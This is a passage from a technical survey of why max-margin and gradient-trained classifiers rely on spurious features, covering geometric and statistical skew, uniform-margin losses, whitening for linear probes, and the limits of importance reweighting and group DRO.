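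In general, let V be the smallest norm of a classifier that uses only the invariant features and separates the whole training set with every score at least 1. Let v be the smallest norm that does the same for the minority alone. A classifier that ignores the spurious feature needs norm at least V. A classifier that uses the spurious feature for the majority needs an invariant rule only for the minority. If v is much smaller than V, the second classifier has the smaller norm, so max-margin training selects it. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap between V and v a geometric skew. The argument resembles the one about the norm needed for memorisation, but it doesn't require separate noise features.

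Their theorem bounds q in terms of the ratio κ = v/V. In its simplified form, for any easy-to-learn task,

1 − 2√κ ≤ q ≤ 1/κ − 1.

The lower bound comes from building a classifier that uses the shortcut. This classifier doubles the smallest-norm invariant rule for the minority and adds enough spurious weight to make q = 1. Minority examples score at least 2 − 1 = 1. Majority examples score at least 0 + 1 = 1, provided that the minority's rule doesn't put any of them on the wrong side. The classifier's squared norm is 4v² + 1/B².

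The max-margin classifier can't have a larger norm than this. If its q is below 1, its invariant part must contribute at least 1 − q on every training example, which requires a norm of at least (1 − q)V. When 1/B² is negligible, then (1 − q)V ≤ 2v, or q ≥ 1 − 2κ.

For the upper bound, the invariant part has to contribute at least 1 + q to the margin on every minority example, which takes a norm of at least (1 + q)v. A classifier that ignores the spurious feature needs a norm of only V, so (1 + q)v can't exceed V.

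| Norm ratio κ | Published lower bound, 1 − 2√κ | Lower bound from the proof, 1 − 2κ | Published upper bound, 1/κ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Reversing the background of a majority example with a score of exactly 1 lowers the score by 2q, so the classifier gets the example wrong once q exceeds 0.5. At κ = 0.04, even the published lower bound on q implies a score of −0.2 or less after the reversal. At κ = 0.25, the published bounds allow anything from no reliance on the spurious feature to heavy reliance. At κ = 1, the lower bound is useless, but the upper bound forces q to be zero.

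Both published bounds are loose. The lower bound has √κ where the proof supports κ, which makes a large difference at small ratios. The upper bound of 24 is far too high whenever the smallest-norm rule that fits the minority also classifies the majority correctly. In that case q can't exceed 1, because a larger q would give both the invariant and the spurious weights a larger norm than those of the shortcut classifier above. For κ = 0.04, these two corrections narrow the range of q from 0.6–24 to 0.92–1, again neglecting 1/B². Nagarajan and colleagues say that they did not aim for tight numbers. Their full theorem also keeps the terms that depend on B, and its lower bound applies only if the minority's norm is less than about half the majority's.

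### Why the norm grows

The theorem explains failure only when κ is small, but it doesn't prove that κ will be small. Adding an example can't reduce the norm needed to separate the data, because it only adds a constraint. But the norm could stay the same, as it does when the new example is a copy of one of the four points.

Nagarajan and colleagues therefore measured the norm. On the random features of MNIST, it kept growing as the training set went from 100 to 6,400 examples, and it also grew on two classes of CIFAR-10. For neural networks, they measured how far the weights moved from their starting values before the network fitted the data. This distance also grew with the size of the dataset, although on CIFAR-10 it levelled off when they shrank the step size during training. They suspect that this growth happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but leave the explanation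 to future work.

How small the minority must be for a given κ depends on how fast the norm grows with the number of examples. If it grew with the square root of that number, κ would be 0.25 when one example in 16 belongs to the minority, and 0.04 when one in 625 does. Slower growth would require a smaller minority.

The clearest numerical test used a linear max-margin classifier to predict obesity level in a health dataset of 1,892 people from 20 features such as height, weight and habits. When use of public transport was nearly unrelated to obesity in the training data, the classifier's weight on that feature was only 0.008 of the length of its weight vector, and it classified every test example correctly. Nagarajan and colleagues then selected a training set in which public transport use matched the label for 581 people and opposed it for 10. The weight on that feature rose to 0.12 of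 the vector's length, and test accuracy was 99.5% where transport use matched the label and 57.2% where it didn't.

The drop is large, but the task isn't a clean example of the theorem. The 20 features also include driving, cycling, motorcycling and walking as separate yes-or-no entries. Someone whose main transport is a car doesn't mainly use public transport, so the classifier can recover the spurious feature from the supposedly invariant ones. The figure of 0.12 may therefore understate how much the classifier relies on transport.

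### Image networks with lines and tints

Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for the geometric failure in ResNets, for which the theorem is only a guide. They drew coloured lines through each CIFAR-10 picture, using ten colour patterns, one for each class. In training, the pattern matched the class in half the pictures and was one of the other nine in the rest. Accuracy was 84.6% on test pictures with the same link between pattern and class, and 72.5% on pictures without it. This task is close to the easy-to-learn tasks, except that it has ten classes and ten values of the spurious feature.

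The second experiment had no visible spurious correlation. The task was to tell cats from dogs, with 18,000 training photographs. Nearly all of them had a blue tint, and 0.1% (about 20) had a green one, regardless of the animal. On test photographs that were all green, accuracy was 58%, a drop of more than 20 points. The failure was less severe when 10% of the training photographs were green.

This happens because of how the tint divides a picture between two colour channels. A blue-tinted picture has 95% of its brightness in the blue channel and 5% in the green, and a green-tinted picture has the reverse. The two channels add up to the same picture under either tint, so their sum is an invariant feature. Blue minus green is the picture multiplied by 0.9 for blue tints and by −0.9 for green ones. A pattern in this difference that separates cats from dogs in the blue majority therefore predicts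 the wrong label in the green minority. This pattern is the spurious feature, even though colour alone carries no information about the label.

In the third experiment, every CIFAR-10 picture had a line in its last colour channel, whatever its class. Making the line brighter in testing reduced accuracy by at least 27 points, to 57.6%. The fifth constraint fails here because the channel contains both the line and a faint copy of the picture, so a network that uses the copy also responds to the line. When the experimenters removed the copy and left only the line, brightening the line no longer affected accuracy, which supports this explanation.

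### Statistical skew

Even on the four-point dataset, a classifier relies on the spurious feature if training stops early, as it always does in practice. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 2,048 examples drawn from the four points. After thousands of passes through the data, the spurious share of the weights appeared to have settled above zero, and it was higher for larger p, although its limit is exactly zero for every p below 1.

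The exponential loss with B = 1 allows an exact solution. Start from zero weights and let the step size become very small, so that t measures the total length of all steps taken (1,000 steps of size 0.001 make t = 1). The majority makes up a fraction p of the data and has a score of a + q, which grows at a rate of 2p·e^(−(a+q)). The minority's score, a − q, grows at a rate of 2(1 − p)·e^(−(a−q)). Solving these equations gives

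a + q = ln(1 + 2pt)

a − q = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

Half the difference between the two lines is q, and half their sum is a. The table below gives the solution for p = 0.9, where nine cows in ten stand on grass. Its last two columns give the paper's bounds on q/a for this dataset, which are ln((1 + 2p)/(3 − 2p))/ln(1 + 3t), for t ≥ 1, and ln(p/(1 − p))/ln(1 + 2t).

| Training time t | Spurious part q | Invariant part a | Ratio q/a | Lower bound | Upper bound |
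|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 2.02 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.08 | 4.12 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 6.40 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.10 | 13.30 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The spurious weight q never shrinks. At first, when all the losses are similar, each step increases it in proportion to 2p − 1, the excess of majority over minority examples. Its growth slows as the minority's loss becomes larger relative to the majority's, and the two groups' effects on it balance at q = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 for p = 0.9. The ratio q/a falls only because a, the invariant feature's weight, keeps growing. Since a grows logarithmically, the ratio would not reach 0.01 until t is about 10⁴⁸.

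Nagarajan and colleagues extended this result to any easy-to-learn task in which the invariant features have identical distributions in the majority and minority training examples. The max-margin classifier then doesn't rely on the spurious feature, so any reliance comes from stopping early. Up to constant factors, the ratio of the spurious part of an example's score to the invariant part lies between

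ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t and ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t.

The numerators are 0.38 and 2.20 at p = 0.9, and both are zero at p = 0.5. These bounds add the dependence on p to the general 1/log t rate of Soudry and colleagues.

A leftover spurious weight doesn't always cause errors. In the four-point example, the minority's score a − q is positive from the first step on, so the classifier labels all four groups correctly. At t = 1,000, it would mislabel a cow only if the background value were below −5.8, whereas the training values were ±1. Stopping early causes errors when the background becomes much stronger than in training, or when a new example's invariant features are weak.

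### Separating the two causes by duplication

Both skews can simultaneously affect a network trained on ordinary data. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the second by copying examples, which changes how often gradient descent uses them but doesn't change the max-margin classifier.

One experiment used two versions of each of 30,000 MNIST digits, one with a spurious channel that matched the label and one with a channel that opposed it. These 60,000 images formed the control set, which has neither skew because every digit appears once in each group. The experimental set added duplicates of the majority images so that they outnumbered the minority ten to one, for a total of 330,000 images. A fully connected network trained on the experimental set lost more accuracy than one trained on the control set when the spurious channel's brightness and its link to the label changed at test time. Since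 the two sets contain the same distinct images, the difference can't come from harder examples in the majority.

A ResNet gave the same result on CIFAR-10 pictures with coloured lines. The control set had 50,000 images, made by combining each of 5,000 pictures with all ten colour patterns. The experimental set had 455,000 images. But here even the network trained on the control set was not completely robust to changes in the lines. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect further causes specific to how neural networks learn.

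The two skews need different remedies. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that repeating minority examples until the groups are equal in size addresses the statistical skew but not the geometric one, because the copies add no new constraints on the margin. Changing the margin required of each group addresses the geometric skew, but may not help with the statistical one if training stops early. Nguyen, Nagarajan and Neyshabur (2021), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, interpreted existing robustness methods as remedies for one skew or the other.

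### Are the skews necessary for failure?

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the two skews can cause failure and also that, in easy-to-learn tasks, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent relies on the spurious feature only if at least one skew is present. The upper bounds support this. With κ = 1, the max-margin classifier has q = 0, and with p = 0.5 and matching invariant distributions, gradient descent from zero weights never acquires a spurious weight.

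The bounds guarantee less when a skew is small but present. At κ = 0.9, the published upper bound on q is 0.11, but at κ = 0.5 it is already 1, which is enough to reverse some predictions. The finite-time theorem also assumes no geometric skew, so it gives no rate for data with both kinds of skew, which is the usual case. Both theorems bound the spurious part of the score, so the number of new minority examples that a classifier gets wrong still depends on how many of them have a weak invariant feature.

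The claim applies only to the easy-to-learn tasks. If any of the five constraints is broken, a classifier can fail in another way, though some of these failures, such as those caused by the many weak pixels and the brighter line, amount to a geometric skew with no minority. The claim doesn't extend to neural networks, even as a conjecture, because the ResNet trained on the CIFAR-10 control set still responded to the lines, although that set had neither skew.

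## How the scale of a feature decides what the margin prefers

In the 1,000-point example, cutting the spurious feature from ±5 to ±1 prevented the failure, even though it didn't change how often the feature agreed with the label.

To see where the failure starts, let the spurious feature be ±B and keep everything else the same. As before, p and q are the amounts that the invariant and spurious features add to a majority point's score. Contributing q now takes a weight of q/B, so the term q²/25 in the squared norm becomes q²/B². The minimum is at

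q = 2B²/(3B² + 7) and p = (5 − 4q)/14.

| Spurious scale B | Invariant part p | Spurious part q | Score of a new minority point, p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 | +0.100 |
| 1.29 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.237 | 0.421 | −0.184 |
| 5 | 0.183 | 0.610 | −0.427 |
| Very large | 0.167 | 0.667 | −0.500 |

Once B exceeds about 1.29, the classifier misclassifies every new minority point, even though the spurious feature matches the label on 90% of the training points at every scale.

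A large scale does harm here only because the noise features can make up for the minority's low scores. In the four-point dataset, which has no noise features, the max-margin classifier ignores the background for every B.

### Failure with fewer parameters than examples

Memorising usually brings to mind a model with more parameters than examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that a classifier with fewer parameters than examples can fail in the same way. They studied a "linear perception task", a model of problems such as recognising hair colour, where the input itself settles the label. Each input has d coordinates:

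- one spurious coordinate, equal to Bz, where z is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label y;
- one invariant coordinate, equal to y, with no noise at all;
- d − 2 noise coordinates, each drawn from a standard normal distribution.

A logistic regression model trained on 1,000 examples, with d = 300 and B = 10, reached a training loss of around 10⁻⁹ after 50,000 passes through the data, but its test accuracy was below 40%. The spurious coordinate matched the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. The model classified about 90% of new majority examples and about 30% of new minority examples correctly, even though a single coordinate would have classified all of them correctly.

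Their theorem gives conditions under which q is larger than p. Suppose k of the n training examples belong to the minority. For large enough n, the max-margin classifier has q > p with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) if

- k < n/10,
- d ≥ C₁ k log(3n), and
- B > C₂ √(d/k),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. A new minority example then has a negative average score, p − q. The noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so accuracy on the minority is at most 50%.

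The proof compares the norms of two kinds of classifier. The first ignores the invariant feature and has q close to 1. Majority examples then already have the margin they need, but minority examples start with a margin of −1, so the noise weights have to add about 2 to each. The noise part of an example has a squared length of about d, so memorising k minority examples adds about 4k/d to the squared norm, for a total of about 4k/d + 1/B².

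A classifier with p ≥ q that memorises nothing needs p to be at least ½ to give majority examples a score of 1, so its squared norm is at least ¼. A smaller p combined with memorising can reduce the norm, but the classifier then has to memorise majority examples too. Puli and colleagues show that any classifier with p ≥ q has a squared norm of at least about 1/(4 + d/(10k)), where 10k counts k minority and 9k majority examples. With d = 1,000k and B = 100, this bound is about 0.0096, while the spurious classifier has a squared norm of about 0.0041.

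The failure doesn't require overparameterisation. The spurious classifier memorises only the minority, so d has to be large compared with k, not n. The invariant coordinate separates the data however many examples there are.

The theorem's constants are far too large for it to apply to the simulation. The proof gives a C₁ of about 5.6 million. With d < n, the theorem therefore requires more than 100 million training examples for even one minority example, and a B in the thousands. The classifier in the proof also wouldn't separate the simulated data, because d is only about three times k there, so the noise weights that memorise the minority would typically shift a majority example's score by more than 1. The theorem proves that a classifier with d < n can fail, but the evidence that this happens at ordinary sizes comes from the simulation.

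In another run, with d = 200, the classifier still gave the spurious feature some weight but reached 100% test accuracy, so a nonzero q is not enough to predict errors. Puli and colleagues criticise the analysis by Nagarajan and colleagues for not comparing q with p.

An L2 penalty, the usual remedy for overfitting, didn't solve the problem. With d = 800, a penalty of 10⁻⁸ raised test accuracy to about 50%. Smaller penalties made little difference, and larger ones made accuracy worse than no penalty. The likely reason is again scale, in that when the norm is limited, the spurious feature and the noise together lower the loss more than the invariant feature does.

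### Equal scores on every example

A classifier that uses only the invariant coordinate gives all training examples the same score y(w·x), while one that relies on the spurious feature tends to give the majority higher scores than the minority. The max-margin criterion does not penalize this difference, since it only requires every score to be at least 1. Puli and colleagues therefore propose training for "uniform margins", meaning equal scores on all training examples.

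In the linear perception task with d < n, if every training example has the same positive score b, then with probability 1 the invariant weight is b and all other weights are zero. Requiring equal scores gives n equations in d unknowns. The invariant rule solves them, and no other solution exists because the noise is random and the training set contains both groups.

To push scores towards a common value, they use losses that fall as the score s rises to some point and increase after it. They call these losses MARG-CTRL, for margin control, and test four:

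- **σ-damp** applies the logistic loss to s/(1 + e^(s/T)) instead of s. This quantity peaks at 0.278T, when s is about 1.278T, so the loss is lowest there.
- **σ-stitch** is the ordinary logistic loss up to a score u. Beyond u it replaces s by 2u − s, so that a score of u + 1 is penalised as much as u − 1.
- **marg-log** adds c·log(1 + s²) to the logistic loss.
- **Spectral decoupling**, an existing method, adds c·s². With c = 0.1, the loss on an example is lowest at a score of about 1.18.

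On the linear task, all four losses did better than ordinary training, and σ-stitch, marg-log and spectral decoupling reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes. Puli and colleagues also trained a small two-layer network on 3,000 examples with d = 100. Its test accuracy stayed below 40% with the logistic loss and reached 100% with the MARG-CTRL losses.

The uniqueness proof doesn't extend to overparameterised models, because they can give all training examples equal scores in many ways. In the 1,000-point example above, the noise weights bring every training point to a score of exactly 1, so the max-margin classifier already has uniform margins, yet with B = 5 it misclassifies every new minority point.

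For large networks, the evidence for these losses comes from experiments. Puli and colleagues used three datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and mentions of demographic groups are the spurious attribute. They compared ordinary training with their four losses and with two existing methods, Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast. Both existing methods train an ordinary model, use it to guess which examples belong to the minority, and then train a second model with those guesses.

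The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first number in each cell comes from models tuned with group labels on the validation data, and the second from models tuned without any group labels.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
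| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

Without group labels, each of the four new losses beat every other method on every dataset. With group labels, their advantage over the two-stage methods is clear only on Waterbirds. Each number is an average of two runs, and the 72.8% for ordinary training on CelebA has a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the small differences mean little. A pass through CelebA took about 20 minutes with the new losses, the same as with ordinary training, compared with 80 minutes for Just Train Twice and 180 for Correct-n-Contrast.

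Ordinary training did much better here than in the 2019 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, whose networks fitted nearly every training example. Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the weight decay (a form of L2 penalty) and the stopping point. On CelebA, ordinary training exceeded 60% with only two of the eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay, while each MARG-CTRL loss exceeded 70% with all eight. This comparison somewhat favours the MARG-CTRL losses, because Puli and colleagues tuned those losses' extra settings separately for each combination.

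CelebA isn't a perfect perception task either. A σ-damp model trained on groups of equal size had a worst-group accuracy of 89%, and many of the pictures it got wrong were mislabeled.

### The margin in whitened coordinates

In the linear task, B sets the scale of one known coordinate. In a neural network's representation, a feature may be spread over hundreds of coordinates, so its scale isn't obvious. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) measure scale by variance. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a representation that a network has already learned.

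Their argument starts from the covariance matrix of the inputs, after subtracting the mean. Its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue λ_k is the variance along u_k. Whitening divides the data by their standard deviation in each of these directions, which makes all the variances equal to 1. To keep the scores the same, the weights have to grow by the same factor:

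z_k = (u_k·x)/√λ_k and v_k = √λ_k (u_k·w).

The square roots cancel in the product v_k z_k, so w·x = v·z. They don't cancel in the norm. Since ‖w‖² is the sum of (u_k·w)² over all directions, and u_k·w = v_k/√λ_k, the max-margin problem becomes

minimise Σ v_k²/λ_k subject to yᵢ(v·zᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

(Directions with zero variance drop out, because weight on them would lengthen w without changing any training score.)

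Each squared coefficient is divided by the variance of its direction, so a coefficient of a given size adds less to the squared norm in a high-variance direction. In the 1,000-point example with B = 5, the covariance matrix of the two features has eigenvalues of about 25.6 and 0.35, so the same coefficient adds 73 times less in the high-variance direction than in the other. That direction is almost entirely the spurious feature. With B = 1, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, the ratio is 9, and the high-variance direction combines the two features equally.

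Holstege and colleagues call this preference a simplicity bias because they define simple features as those with high variance. They measure a classifier's simplicity by the variance of its scores divided by ‖w‖². An L2 penalty of fixed strength has the same bias, because in whitened coordinates it too becomes a sum of v_k²/λ_k. This change of coordinates shows which directions are penalized least, but whether the spurious feature lies along them depends on the data.

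If we whiten the data first and then find the max-margin classifier, the eigenvalues disappear and the quantity to minimise is Σ v_k². This equals the variance of the scores. Because the data are centred and every label is ±1, it can also be written as

(1/(n − 1)) Σ (yᵢ(w·xᵢ))².

Whitened max-margin training therefore minimises the sum of squared scores while keeping every score at 1 or more. Any score above 1 adds to the sum, so if a classifier can give every example a score of exactly 1, it is the solution. This is the uniform margin of Puli and colleagues. In their task with d < n, using uncentred data and the matching form of whitening, the whitened solution uses only the invariant feature. For a linear classifier on centred data, spectral decoupling's penalty on squared scores is the same as an L2 penalty after whitening.

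With more features than examples, whitening may not change the classifier. If the labels are balanced, the whitened solution gives every training example a score of exactly 1, and only one weight vector built from the training inputs does that. In the 1,000-point example with balanced labels in each group, the ordinary max-margin classifier already uses that vector. Whitening therefore leaves the classifier and its errors on new minority points unchanged, whereas cutting B from 5 to 1 removes all of those errors.

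### A limit theorem for whitening

Holstege and colleagues prove that whitening does work in a limit with more noise features than examples. They use the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues, again with N noise features of combined squared length σ_noise². But they give the invariant and spurious features the same noise level σ, then multiply the spurious feature by a scale γ. The labels are balanced, and ρ is the correlation between the label and the spurious attribute in training.

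As n and N grow with N/n approaching a constant ψ > 1, the whitened max-margin weights converge to

invariant weight → (1 + σ² − ρ²)/((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

spurious weight × γ → ρσ²/((1 + σ²)² − ρ²).

When σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, the attribute matches the label in 90% of the training examples. The invariant weight is then 0.37/0.3801, or about 0.97, and the scaled spurious contribution is 0.008/0.3801, or about 0.02. A new minority example gets an average score of 0.95. This score doesn't depend on the scale γ, because the spurious weight is inversely proportional to γ.

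The 1,000-point example is consistent with this because the theorem fixes the noise length while the number of examples grows without limit, so memorising them all eventually requires too large a weight norm. In the example, the squared noise length is 1,800 for only 1,000 points. Holstege and colleagues ran simulations between these two cases, with n = 1,000, γ = 5 and σ_noise² = 400. For N = 2,000, the formula in their proof, before taking the limit, gives contributions of about 0.64 and 0.28. These are far from 0.97 and 0.02, but enough to classify most minority examples correctly. In the simulations, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when N was below n, and still did much better than ordinary training when N was larger.

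The assumption that both features are equally noisy also matters. The limit is the least-squares fit of the label to the two features, which relies more on whichever feature predicts better. If the invariant and spurious features had noise of standard deviation 1 and 0.1, the same calculation would give contributions of 0.27 and 0.58 respectively, and new minority examples would have a negative average score. A less noisy feature therefore keeps its advantage even after whitening removes the effect of scale.

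### Estimating the variances

Whitening also has a problem when N is close to n. Some directions then have almost no variance in the training sample, so dividing by their standard deviations greatly inflates them. In the theorem, with σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, the noise features change a new example's score by a random amount with standard deviation 0.099/√(ψ − 1). At ψ = 2 this is 0.099, which is too small to matter next to an average score of 0.95. At ψ = 1.01 it is 0.99, and the classifier misclassifies about one in six new minority examples. Plain whitening also performed poorly in simulations with N = n.

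Holstege and colleagues therefore use covariance shrinkage, which adjusts each estimated eigenvalue before whitening. Shrinkage mattered less on real data. Average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA was higher with shrinkage, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Whitening real representations

For the benchmarks, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation words are the spurious attribute because they are common in contradictions. They then trained L2-penalised logistic regression on each network's final representation, without group labels.

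On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation, which scales each coordinate to unit variance but leaves the correlations between them unchanged. Whitening also improved worst-group accuracy significantly on CelebA.

Holstege and colleagues' approach made no significant difference on MultiNLI, although the classifier came to rely on lower-variance directions, as it had on the image datasets. They suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They acknowledge that their approach assumes high-variance features are spurious, and that it doesn't address other causes of failure, such as the skews described by Nagarajan and colleagues.

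Whitening also helped less when added to methods that already correct for spurious features, including two forms of last-layer retraining. Those two improved on Waterbirds, but most other differences were insignificant. Adding whitening to NeuronTune lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

A more general objection to whitening is that it discards information a model needs. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, studied models whose first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction. They proved that such a model can generalise only from the inner products between examples, which measure how similar the examples are. Whitening removes some of this information, and the amount depends on the number of dimensions.

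According to an abstract of the same work, *Whitening and second order optimization both destroy information about the dataset* (2021), no generalisation is possible in the extreme case where there are at least as many features as examples and the training and test data are whitened together. This is because whitening n examples in general position with at least n features makes the inner product the same for every pair, as the algebra behind the theorem of Holstege and colleagues shows. A new picture of a cow is then exactly as similar to each camel in the training set as to each cow.

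Holstege and colleagues compute the whitening from training data alone and apply it unchanged to the test data, so this extreme case doesn't arise in their experiments. In response to the broader objection, they argue that the discarded information favours high-variance features, so losing it can help when those features are spurious. On both image datasets, whitening also raised the average accuracy over the four groups, so the gain for the worst group wasn't offset by losses in the others. But when the high-variance features are reliable, whitening removes a preference that would have helped.

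## Reweighting, other losses and group-specific margins

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a factor. Unlike whitening, it can't change which classifier has the widest margin, because these factors don't appear in the max-margin problem. As long as the factors are positive, they change the path gradient descent takes but not the direction it converges to.

### Why the weights drop out

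Wang, Chatterji and colleagues point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2022) that giving an example a whole-number weight is the same as duplicating it, which leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged. The same happens in the duplication experiments of Nagarajan and colleagues.

The shape of the logistic loss explains how the weights lose their effect. At large scores s the loss is close to e^(−s), and multiplying it by a weight ω gives

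ω e^(−s) = e^(−(s − ln ω)).

A weight of ω therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's score by ln ω. For the blond men in CelebA, ω is about 117 and ln ω is 4.76. Since a score is the distance to the boundary times ‖w‖, this is like moving the photograph closer to the boundary by 4.76/‖w‖, which is 0.24 when ‖w‖ is 20 and 0.024 when it is 200. The shift slowly shrinks to zero as w grows during training.

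Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved this for any fixed positive weights. The weights change the constant in front of the 1/log t convergence rate, but not the rate or the limit. Part of that constant shrinks as the weights get closer to each training example's share of the max-margin solution. In the 1,000-point example, a minority point's share is 6.9 times a majority point's. Balancing the groups means weighting minority points nine times as heavily, which is close to this ratio. If anything, this may speed up the later convergence to a classifier that gets every new minority point wrong.

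The same paper also covers data that no linear classifier can separate. The loss on the inseparable part has its minimum at a finite w that depends on the example weights. This is why reweighting worked for the small models of Sagawa and colleagues and stopped working once the models could fit all the training data.

### The effect in neural networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018) observed that the effect of importance weighting can fade during training, before there was a proof. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, they trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network labelled "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number.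 For each weighting, they took a majority vote over nine random starts. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models then agreed on the label of a test picture. Models with the same weighting but different random starts agreed 78% of the time.

This experiment applied class weights to balanced data without a planted spurious feature, and cats and dogs are distinct enough that one classifier could separate them correctly under any weighting. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated it with 5% of the training labels flipped, and the weights still made little difference once the network had fitted the data. The effect of the weights took a long time to disappear. A BERT model for detecting paraphrases, usually fine-tuned for three or four passes over the data, needed more than 100 before its results under the most extreme weightings settled.

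An L2 penalty and batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside a network, each restored some of the importance weights' influence. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton suggest that the L2 penalty works by keeping the model's parameters from growing to the point where the support vectors dominate. However, the strength of the correction then depends on settings unrelated to the importance weights, a drawback that *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also notes.

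### Weights that change during training

Fixed weights might fail because they don't respond to how training is going. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method in the 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues, updates the weights during training so that the group with the highest loss gains weight fastest. After each step, it multiplies the weight of group k by e^(νR_k), where R_k is the group's current average loss and ν is a positive constant, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

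*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) showed that this needn't help either. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss.) Its theorem covers every method that minimises a weighted sum of the examples' losses, even if the weights change at every step. Suppose the training inputs are linearly independent and each example's weight stays above some positive number. If the logistic loss goes to zero and the direction of w converges, the limit is the max-margin direction. If the weights also converge to positive values, small enough steps guarantee that the loss goes to zero and the direction converges.

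The weights must stay positive because an example with zero weight no longer imposes a constraint, which is why subsampling changes the limit. Zhai and colleagues didn't prove that the weights in group DRO always converge, but the weights did converge in a small test with six MNIST digits, five zeros and a one. With the squared loss, ordinary training, reweighting and group DRO all ended at the same model weight vector, because every update is a combination of the training inputs and only one vector reachable through such updates fits all six labels.

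A mild L2 penalty doesn't help. In the six-digit test, the three methods still reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1. A penalty of 10 separated them, but the training loss no longer reached zero.

For very wide networks trained with the squared loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that the predictions under any such weighting approach those of ordinary training as the width grows. The proof does not carry over to the logistic loss, because the network's weights grow without limit and the linear approximation it relies on breaks down. For that loss, they could only treat networks trained with an L2 penalty. If the training loss falls below ε despite the penalty, the network agrees with a max-margin classifier on every input that this classifier scores above C/√(−ln 2ε), where C is an unspecified constant. This threshold is 0.51C for ε = 0.01 and still 0.28C for ε = 0.000001, so the guarantee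 is of little use for inputs near the boundary.

### Losses with a heavier tail

The weights disappear because the logistic loss has an exponential tail. Wang and colleagues replace the tail with a power of the score. Their loss is 1/s^α for scores above 1 (in its simplest form), and below 1 it can be any decreasing function that joins on smoothly and keeps the whole loss convex. Multiplying by a weight now gives

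ω/s^α = 1/(s/ω^(1/α))^α.

The weight divides the score by a fixed factor instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Doubling w doubles all the scores but leaves this factor alone, so the weight matters as much late in training as it did early on. Wang and colleagues proved that on separable data, gradient descent converges to the unit vector w that minimises

Σ ωᵢ/(yᵢ(w·xᵢ))^α

among those that classify every training example correctly. All examples affect this sum, including those far from the boundary, and the ones with larger weights end up with larger margins.

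Their main theorem shows that this can lower the test error. It concerns unequal classes, and there are no spurious features in it. The inputs of the two classes cluster around perpendicular centres of the same length ‖μ‖, with noise of roughly unit size in each of d coordinates. The larger class has τ times as many training examples as the smaller one, but the two are equally common in testing. The theorem assumes that

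- the signal is strong: ‖μ‖² ≥ C n² log(n/δ);
- the dimension is higher still: d ≥ C n‖μ‖²;
- the training set has at least C log(1/δ) examples.

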